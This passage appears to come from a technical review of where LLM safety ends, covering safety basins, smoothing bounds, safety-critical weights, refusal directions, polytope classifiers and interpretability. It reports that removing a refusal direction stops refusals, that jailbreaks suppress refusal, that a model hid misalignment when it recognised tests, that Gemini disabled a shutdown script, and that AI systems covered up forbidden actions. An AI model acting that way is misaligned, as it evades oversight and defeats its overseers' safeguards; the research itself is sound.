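The explanation is geometric. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. To compute it for two directions of length 1, multiply their components pair by pair and add up the products. For random directions, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the more dimensions there are, the more complete the cancellation. In *n* dimensions, the expected size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, is about

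√(2/(*πn*)).

The formula gives 0.08 for 100 dimensions and roughly 0.000009 for Qwen's 7.6 billion weights. Peng and colleagues use it to justify treating two random directions as perpendicular. It applies equally to the angle between a random direction and the worst one.

Suppose only *k* of the *n* dimensions are dangerous. The squared components of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, and no dimension is more likely than another to have a large component, so each squared component averages 1/*n* and the dangerous ones together average *k*/*n*. If a million of 7.6 billion dimensions are dangerous, they account for an average of 0.013% of the squared length, which corresponds to about 1% of the length. Nobody knows *k* for a language model, and the weights that matter for safety are hard to identify.

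Noise of 0.003 per weight across Qwen's *n* = 7.6 billion weights moves the model a total distance of 0.003 × √*n*, or about 260 (251 in the table, because Chen and colleagues round *n* down to 7 billion). But along any single direction chosen in advance, the noise typically moves the model only 0.003. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved it 27 along one direction, about 9,000 times as far.

The plot can greatly overstate how far a model is from becoming unsafe. Consider a hypothetical model that is unsafe only when it has moved more than 0.01 either way along one particular direction. A random move would typically have to be about 0.01 × 87,000 = 870 long to cross that boundary. The plot would therefore show a basin with a radius of about 870, even though the nearest boundary is 0.01 away.

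Drawing more random directions doesn't solve the problem. The chance that any given one has a cosine above 0.01 with the worst direction is less than 1 in 10<sup>165,000</sup>. Peng and colleagues tried eight directions and found that the average over three was already close to the final value. We would expect this agreement from geometry alone, even if safety dropped sharply in some nearby direction, so it isn't evidence that the basin is safe on every side.

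### Mountain passes that look like valleys

Plots along random directions can also get the shape of a surface wrong. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) studies surfaces that show a network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It looks at saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass.

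The expected curvature along a random direction is the average curvature over all dimensions. If a surface curves upwards with strength 1 in 999,999 dimensions and downwards with strength 1,000 in the remaining one, the average is (999,999 − 1,000)/1,000,000, or about 0.999. Nearly every plot along a random direction would therefore show a valley and miss the steep drop.

Böttcher and Wheeler tested this on an artificial surface that rises along 1,000 directions and falls along hundreds of others. Of 10,000 random two-dimensional plots, only about 0.5% showed a saddle. In two real image classifiers, ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121, random plots also made the point where training ended look like a minimum, but plots along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature showed a saddle. Following the downward curve from that point in DenseNet-121 reduced the training loss by more than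 90%.

This result doesn't apply exactly to the safety basin, because an attack success rate is a count of answers and has no curvature in the ordinary sense. But the same averaging hides a few harmful directions among billions of harmless ones. Böttcher and Wheeler's remedy is to choose directions by their curvature, which resembles Chen and colleagues' search for the worst direction.

### What the basin can guarantee

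A random basin does imply something about the worst direction, but very little. Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee from randomized smoothing, a method that replaces a model's score with the average score of many noisy copies. Let *p* be the average safety score, from 0 to 1, when every weight receives noise of standard deviation *σ*. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance *r* in any direction at all, the new average is at least

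Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/*σ*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a normally distributed cloud around the original model. If 90% of the copies are safe, the worst case is that all the unsafe ones lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the fine-tuning. For 10% of a normal distribution to lie beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the cloud one standard deviation towards the boundary leaves a gap of 0.28, so about 61% of the copies are still safe (Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61).

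With *σ* = 0.003 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee runs out quickly:

| Distance moved by fine-tuning | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.009 | 0.04 |

The noise moves the weights by about 260 in total, but the guarantee has already dropped to 0.61 at a distance of 0.003, which is smaller by a factor of √*n*, or roughly 87,000. This is because the noise is only 0.003 wide along the line of fine-tuning, and the bound depends on that width. Chen and colleagues list 0.1 as the guaranteed distance for Qwen, but with these values their formula gives a guarantee of practically zero at that distance. Even 0.1 would be far short of the 27 that harmful fine-tuning moved the model.

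The guarantee also applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh noise to its weights before answering, rather than to the original model that people use. It limits the average over that noise. The original model has no such protection, and its plot drops sharply in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues give a version for a single noisy copy, but it subtracts a term that depends on how sharply the original model can change, and nobody has a useful limit on that.

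The same bound also applies to changes in the input. Replacing a word changes the numbers that enter the network's first layer, and a suitable change to the weights could have the same effect. In Qwen, the guarantee covers only trivial replacements, such as swapping certain punctuation marks or adding a space before a word.

A wider basin would give a stronger guarantee, so Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model while adding noise to its weights. The resulting model could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original incoherent. However, it performed only about as well as a model that had never had the first stage of training, so the team suggests adding the noise during that stage instead. They estimate that the basin could be made five times as wide, but guaranteeing 0.61 at a distance of 27 would require a basin about 9,000 times as wide.

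### What the pictures are good for

Landscape plots are still useful for showing whether a model stays safe after small accidental changes to its weights, and for comparing models under the same conditions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to compare four ways of fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, and its own method scores highest, at 56.1.

Even accidental changes to a model's weights can make it less safe. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), adding random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently made attacks succeed more often. Attacks also succeeded more often after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. People often quantize open models to run them on their own computers, so a flat basin in one test does not guarantee that a model will stay safe in ordinary use.

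The plots are most useful when researchers choose a direction for a reason. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, started from the alignment direction, the difference between a model's weights after and before its safety training. They measured how far each of three models could move along it before becoming unsafe, and compared this with a direction obtained by harmful fine-tuning:

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction |
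|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The first is 13 to 67 times as large as the second. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", a corridor along the alignment direction.

Their method, AsFT, is designed to keep fine-tuning inside the corridor. It splits each change to the weights into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the perpendicular part. In one test, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which 10% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests. AsFT reduced this to 4.0%, with the same 84.3% accuracy on news articles. For Llama 3, unsafe answers fell from 73.6% to 15.2%, which is still far from safe.

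The geometric explanation is less convincing than these results. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction is unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, because the cosine between them is about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for a random direction. But two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the comparison figure is hundreds of times too high for a calculation over all the weights. Almost every direction in such a space is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including those of most useful changes.

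AsFT may therefore work partly by limiting how far the weights move overall. The direction of movement also seems to matter. Lisa, a rival method that also limits drift, averaged 14.5% unsafe answers across five data mixtures, compared with 4.1% for AsFT. Harmful answers also stayed frequent when the penalty was applied to movement along the alignment direction instead.

Another defence targets the harmful direction. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the training procedure computes which small change to the weights would best teach the model to give harmful answers. It simulates a step of fixed length in that direction, measures how quickly the step moves the model towards harmful answers, and adjusts the real weights to slow that movement. This protects against the attacks that the developer simulates, but an attacker with different data may change the weights in a different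 direction.

### Does training wander into unsafe regions?

If unsafe directions are so rare, ordinary training might be expected to miss them too. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, proves a version of this idea. Training uses a random selection of examples at each step, so the weights move downhill on the loss with some random jostling. Langevin dynamics is a standard mathematical model of such movement:

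*dQ* = −∇*J*(*Q*) *dt* + *σ* *dW*.

*Q* is the list of weights, *J* is the loss, and −∇*J* points downhill. The last term adds random noise of strength *σ*.

After a long time, the weights settle into a cloud around the lowest point of the loss. If the noise is strong enough, the probability of finding them in a given unsafe set shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, because each dimension multiplies the cloud's volume and leaves the unsafe set with a smaller share of it. For example, if every dimension multiplied the volume by 1.01, a thousand dimensions would cut the unsafe share by a factor of about 21,000. This holds for unsafe sets whose size does not grow quickly with the number of dimensions. If the noise is weak, training stays away from unsafe weights for a different reason, which is their higher loss.

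Reaching that state takes time, and the weights can pass through an unsafe set on the way. Oberman's example has a single weight that starts at 10 and settles around 0, and the unsafe set is the interval from 4 to 6. The probability that the weight is in this interval is zero at the start, about 75% halfway through, and about 0.003% at the end. The general bound becomes informative only after a period that grows in proportion to the number of weights. A second bound holds at all times but requires the starting weights to be spread out, so it does not apply to a fine-tuning run, which starts from one exact set of weights.

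Oberman notes that the theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, although some of the results extend to less regular shapes. Real loss surfaces have many valleys, so he takes the assumption to describe fine-tuning or late training within one of them. The noise must be equally strong in every direction, which it is not in real training.

Oberman also assumes that unsafe weights have a noticeably higher loss than the best ones. A deceptive model that performs well in training while hiding bad behaviour would violate this assumption, and he explicitly excludes such models. In the safety case that motivated his work, a separate guardrail has to deal with them.

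Finally, the lowest point of the loss must itself be safe. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples replaces the loss with one that rewards harmful answers. The new loss's lowest point is unsafe, and training moves the model directly toward weights that random noise would almost never reach.

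## The search for safety-critical weights and refusal directions

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so its safety may depend on a small share of them. If researchers could identify those weights, developers could freeze them while customers fine-tuned the rest. Similarly, if refusal depended on a single direction in activation space, a monitor could measure the model's activations along it to tell how close the model was to answering a dangerous request.

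### Four ways to pick out safety-critical weights

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding what they call a safety region. This is a set of weights on which safe behaviour depends, not a set of conditions like the safe operating region. The methods differ in what they select:

- SNIP & Wanda selects individual weights. It comes in two versions: SNIP scores each weight by its effect on the model's loss, and Wanda by its effect on the output.
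- SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a weight matrix that stay important across a set of harmful requests.
- NLSR selects from LoRA weights, which are small extra matrices that developers can train while leaving the original weights alone.
- SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

Li and colleagues argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three criteria. Changing the region should change how the model responds to safety-related questions (reliability) without affecting its other abilities (locality). Different sets of harmful requests should also lead to the same region, a criterion they call convergent identifiability. Earlier work had partly checked reliability and locality, but not convergent identifiability.

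To check it, the team ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and compared the ten selections. Their measure was intersection over union, the number of weights that appear in every selection divided by the number that appear in at least one:

IoU = |*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *S*<sub>10</sub>| / |*S*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *S*<sub>10</sub>|.

The score ranges from 0, when two selections have no weights in common, to 1, when they are identical. If one selection contains weights 1 to 4 and another weights 3 to 6, they share two of the six weights, so the score is 0.33.

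The team then repeated the comparison after removing every weight that the same method rated as important for ordinary, harmless requests:

| Method | Overlap of the ten selections | Overlap after removing weights needed for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
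| NLSR on Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover several models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs for how many weights to select. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. The sharp drop in the last column suggests that many weights that matter for safety also matter for ordinary tasks. This is plausible because recognising a request as harmful requires understanding it.

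SafeLayer has no row in the table because the team could not reproduce it. They did confirm the observation it starts from, that activations for harmful and ordinary questions begin to diverge in the middle layers, on all ten datasets. But SafeLayer finds the exact layers by counting how often an altered model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the team could not match the published counts. When they tried three sets of such questions, they got different layers. For Llama 2, the candidates for the last safety layer were 16, 20, 24 and 29.

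### What a moderate overlap can prove

Ten selections can agree closely and still have an overlap of only 0.6, because a weight counts towards the overlap only if all ten include it. Suppose a model has one true core of safety weights, and each selection misses a random 5% of it. The chance that a given core weight appears in all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The union of the selections is almost the whole core, so the overlap cannot exceed about 0.60 even though every selection found 95% of the core.

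Wrong picks lower it further. SNIP and Wanda always select a fixed number of weights, so each core weight they miss makes room for another weight that does not belong. If the wrong picks rarely coincide, ten selections that are each correct for a share *h* of their weights have an overlap of about

*h*<sup>10</sup> / (1 + 10(1 − *h*)).

For *h* = 0.95 this is 0.40. SNIP's lowest score, 0.28, corresponds to selections that are 93% correct, and Wanda's highest, 0.72, to selections that are 98% correct. Even selections that are 90% correct would give 0.17, which is SafeNeuron's score for Mistral after the team removed the weights needed for ordinary requests. Moderate overlap alone therefore does not disprove a common core.

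The pattern of disagreement between selections of safety-critical weights is better evidence than the amount of disagreement. Random errors would make every pair of selections overlap about equally, but SafeNeuron's selections on Llama 3 did not. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection. The tenth came from the original SafeNeuron study and had a slightly different mix of requests. Adding one of the nine last reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. SafeNeuron therefore seems to have found weights that are important for particular requests.

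The team also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content tended to produce more similar selections (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, though from only ten pairs of topics). The correlation was weak with SafeNeuron, at 0.12 to 0.28.

Another possible cause of NLSR's very low score on Mistral is that LoRA stores a change to the weights as the product of two matrices. Quite different pairs of matrices can have the same product, so two training runs could change a model in the same way and still differ in which matrix entries are largest.

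Li and colleagues offer three explanations: the relevant weights may be spread out and vary with the input, the region may have no precise edge, or other parts of the model may take over when the selected ones are frozen. They stress that their results concern how consistent these methods are and do not contradict evidence that the methods can be useful.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They trained only 1% of the weights in models without safety training, and after 100 steps attacks succeeded less than half as often. In safety-trained models, freezing the selected weights kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The selection is therefore useful, but other sets of weights might also be enough to make a model safer. It is less clear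 whether freezing weights also stops deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing a region preserved safety during fine-tuning. They also cite one, by the team behind SNIP & Wanda's safety regions, in which freezing did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

Even a perfect list of safety-critical weights would not show where the boundary lies between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, because the weights are the same for both and only the activations differ.

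### From one refusal direction to a cone

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations at a given layer over many harmful requests, and separately over many harmless ones. They found that the direction from the harmless average to the harmful average largely controls refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing the activations' component along it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

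If refusal depended on nothing else, the boundary would be simple. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation that prompt *x* produces, *r* the refusal direction, and *t* a threshold. The model would refuse whenever

*r* · *h*(*x*) > *t*,

and the edge between refusing and answering would be a flat surface in activation space.

Later work found a more complicated shape. Instead of averaging activations, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions with the strongest control over refusal and the fewest side effects. They found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every direction that can be written as

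*r* = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>*N*</sub>*b*<sub>*N*</sub>, with every *λ* at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>*N*</sub> are perpendicular to one another. With *N* = 2 the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with *N* = 3 it is one corner of a room. Excluding negative values of *λ* matters because a step backwards along any *b* would make refusal less likely.

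The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of these directions lost much of their effect, though less so in larger Qwen models. Five dimensions are still very few compared with the 5,120 in the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, only 0.1% of a random direction's squared length would lie in the space that a five-dimensional cone spans in that model.

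Perpendicular directions do not necessarily represent separate mechanisms. Within one layer, changing an activation along one direction leaves its component along the other the same, but later layers are not linear and can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a change along one direction did affect a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing one leaves the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. The researchers also showed that suitable text can shift a model along one of these directions, without anyone editing its activations directly.

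Their search does not show how many mechanisms there are. It optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have hidden some differences. The team also says it cannot rule out other regions that control refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal with one trade-off

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) collects prompts for 11 categories of refusal. Some concern crime or hate speech, and others concern requests that are incomplete, that exceed the model's abilities, or that assume it has a body. One category is harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

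Each refusal category had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing information or ability.

The team then pushed models along these directions, using 200 prompts in four groups of 50: harmful requests that the model had refused, harmful requests it had answered, harmless requests it had refused, and harmless requests it had answered. The unaltered model was therefore right on exactly half of them. In Gemma, pushing along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful requests to between 92% and 100%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones to between 93% and 100%. Across all three models and all 11 directions, accuracy stayed between 47.5%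 and 53.5%.

All the directions therefore lead to the same trade-off. Moving a model along them changes how readily it refuses, but doesn't make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At the strengths used for these figures, most models refused nearly everything, so some similarity was inevitable. But refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests also rose together when the team used lower strengths.

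The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A direction derived from prompts that treat the model as human made it stress that it is an AI, while one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to one style or subject. Different refusal directions would be different mixtures that all contain the shared core. Pushing activations along random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the team makes no claim about much larger ones.

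The core does not account for every refusal. When the team removed the safety direction, models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds that refusals for lack of knowledge differ from refusals on safety grounds. In six models, the two kinds of refusal were less alike at every layer than matched control prompts were.

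### How one direction and five dimensions can both be right

The number of directions depends partly on what researchers count. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many dimensions are enough to control a behaviour reliably. They define a behaviour as having dimension *t* if control improves as researchers add dimensions up to *t* and hardly improves after that.

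For refusals that come from safety training, Wang and colleagues found *t* = 1 in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, three different ways of choosing the direction gave comparable control. This is compatible with a cone of directions, any one of which can be enough on its own. The two studies are not fully consistent, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions together had more effect than one in Gemma 2 2B, whereas Wang and colleagues saw little gain from additional dimensions.

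When Wang and colleagues instead told models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining how nuclear fission differs from fusion, five dimensions were no longer enough to control the refusals. Refusals given for different reasons may use much the same words ("I cannot assist with..."), but their internal geometry differs. A monitor built around one kind of refusal may therefore misclassify another.

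### The Safety Polytope

A single direction gives a boundary with one flat side. The Safety Polytope, a method from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), uses many directions to learn a safe region in activation space bounded by many flat sides.

The method first passes an activation *h* through a small trained network *g*, giving *z* = *g*(*h*). The safe region is then the set of points that satisfy *K* inequalities:

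*φ*<sub>*k*</sub> · *z* ≤ *ξ*<sub>*k*</sub> for every *k* from 1 to *K*.

Each *φ*<sub>*k*</sub> sets the direction a facet faces, and *ξ*<sub>*k*</sub> sets how far out it lies. A point is unsafe if it breaks any one inequality. Training on examples labelled safe or unsafe adjusts the facets until safe examples lie inside all of them by some margin and unsafe examples lie outside at least one by the same margin. The model's own weights stay the same. If an activation falls outside the region while the model is writing, the method can flag it or move it back inside.

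*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends the original results of Chen and colleagues. They tried between 1 and 60 facets, and protection against attacks stopped improving at around 20 to 30. The polytope withstood attacks from the HarmBench test set while preserving the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Individual facets came to specialise in different kinds of harm, although the training labels did not distinguish between those kinds.

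Uehara and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 harm categories in the BeaverTails dataset. With a sparse autoencoder as *g*, two facets were usually enough. For Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from 95% for misinformation to 99% for drugs and weapons. A single polytope for all categories reached 94.0%, and replacing its flat facets with cones around the unsafe examples raised this to 95.6%. Part of that gain may come from scaling, because the cone method standardised the lengths of its vectors and the polytope method did not.

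These are good scores for a classifier, but half of the test examples were unsafe. The 94.0% version flagged 6.8% of the safe examples and missed 5.2% of the unsafe ones. At the same error rates, if 1,000 messages in a million were unsafe, it would catch about 950 of them and also flag about 68,000 harmless ones.

A smaller trial used the much weaker Qwen2-1.5B and 482 prompts. On its own, the model blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts and answered 96.5% of harmless ones. Adding a polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked to 84.1% but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered to 89.3%. The polytope's check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 milliseconds for a separate safety model.

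### Why a fitted boundary can fail on new inputs

Many different facets can fit the same training examples. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for how dangerous a request's subject is and one for how aggressive its wording is. Every safe training example lies at (0, 0) and every unsafe one at (1, 1). A rule that flags any request with a danger score above 0.5 classifies all of these examples correctly, and so does a rule that applies the same threshold to the aggression score.

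The two rules give different results for requests that the training set lacks. A politely worded request for a nerve agent is at (1, 0), and the aggression rule allows it. The question about killing a Python process is at (0, 1), and the same rule flags it. Another million examples at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would not help, because they fit both rules equally well.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. If every training point *z* is perpendicular to some direction *u*, then *φ* · *z* = (*φ* + *u*) · *z*, so a facet facing along *φ* and one facing along *φ* + *u* classify the training set identically. The two facets can classify a new input differently if it has a large component along *u*. Real training data usually varies at least slightly in every direction, but directions with very little variation cause nearly the same problem. Attackers have a reason to look for inputs with large components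 along these directions.

Testing on held-out data does not reveal the weakness if that data comes from the same source as the training data. Uehara and colleagues tested only on BeaverTails, in English, and left attacks designed to fool the classifier, new types of harm and other languages to future work. The HarmBench results for the original polytope are stronger evidence because they involve attacks, but they cover only the attacks in that test set.

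A polytope also cannot represent a small unsafe pocket surrounded by safe points, because any point on the straight line between two points in a polytope is also inside it. The network *g* may be able to transform the space so that such a pocket falls outside the polytope, but it has to learn this from examples. Cones avoid the restriction because they enclose unsafe points and treat everything else as safe, but this means an unfamiliar kind of harm counts as safe until somebody adds a cone for it.

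Even an exact polytope would describe the model's activations rather than the prompts users write. Anyone with the weights can run the model on a prompt and check which side of the boundary its activation falls on. But listing all the prompts that fall on the wrong side means working backwards through every layer of the network, which is as hard as the original problem.

### Refusal is only one part of safety

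A model's position along a refusal direction shows how inclined it is to refuse, which is different from whether it has recognised a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for refusal and for recognising harm. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. A monitor that read only the refusal direction would miss that signal.

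Influences outside the refusal direction can also affect whether a model refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a direction linked to a compliant persona, which makes refusals less likely. If this direction worked by cancelling the refusal direction, the cosine between the two would be close to −1. It was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the two directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. The persona must therefore affect refusal less directly, and a measurement along the refusal direction would show the change in refusal but not what caused it.

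Many failures also occur on requests that a model should accept. A model can give a patient the wrong dose in answer to a reasonable question, or delete a customer's files while tidying a folder as instructed. Refusing either request would be a failure too, so even a complete understanding of refusal would not show where safe behaviour ends in these cases.

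## What reading a frontier model's internals can show

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produced the refusal directions, originally set out to explain all of a model's behaviours, not only refusal. Anthropic (2023) described the plan as breaking a network into components that people can understand, then using the components and their interactions to reason about the whole. The plan had a safety purpose. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that it is hard to certify a model as safe when nobody knows why it behaves as it does. With a complete list of readable components, an inspector could check that none was dangerous.

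Two leading teams have since moved away from this plan, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026. But the strongest evidence so far that a model's components are readable came in autumn 2026.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

Single neurons are the obvious component to start with, but many respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

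Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions. They convert an activation *h* into a much longer list *f* of feature strengths and then rebuild the activation from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*m*</sub>).

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

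For example, a layer with only two units can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0),  *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−1/2, √3/2),  *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Let each feature's strength be max(0, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> · *h*). If only the first concept is present, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, *h* = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> and the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the method finds the right concepts but at half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if no concepts were present. The method therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

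In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet. It found millions of concepts, according to a reader's summary in the discussion of *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*.

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's features would not show what they do in combination. Suppose the list contains features for bleach, ammonia and cleaning advice. Each is harmless alone, and a household assistant needs all three, but following advice to mix the two chemicals would release toxic gas. Whether the model gives that advice depends on how its later layers respond when all three features are active at particular strengths. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and an inspector who read the list one feature at a time would check none of them. Researchers can observe the combinations that occur in the text they have, but they would still have to predict the rest.

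### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda that year, summarised Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

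The team gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component, others often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Models also now produce long chains of reasoning, sampled partly at random, and use tools along the way, so explaining how a model computes one word explains only a small part of what it does.

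The evidence against sparse autoencoders came from attempts to use them. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations, but could not say what a smaller error would make possible. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. This matters because a classifier that works only on familiar data cannot show where safe behaviour ends elsewhere. The features also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget chosen knowledge.

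Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find things they were not looking for, such as internal signals that distinguish people and places a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the method is useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by building a dataset of examples.

Simple methods have also worked on current models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found a direction in the model's activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

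In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation required no access to the model's internals.

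In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects that demanding a practical benefit may rule out the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team grants that this might be true, wants part of the field to continue with basic science, and accepts that full reverse-engineering may yet succeed. The dispute is about where researchers should put their effort, since neither side believes today's methods can produce the complete list.

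### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason to read a model's internals is that its written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations might detect what the text leaves out.

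The second reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. One case occurred during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted and what in its context led to the action. They start from a known failure and look for the change in conditions that would have prevented it. This can locate the boundary of safe behaviour near that failure, but it cannot find failures that have not happened yet.

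Lindsey also remarks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, the safe operating region may be patchy, and good behaviour in situations like the training examples is weak evidence of how the model will behave in others.

### The case for readable neurons

Both teams changed course partly because taking a network apart had proved hard. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that networks never needed taking apart, because most of their neurons are readable as they are. He helped discover the example that first persuaded the field of superposition, an image model that appeared to store information about cars in a group of neurons for dogs. He now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination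 to recover the information about cars.

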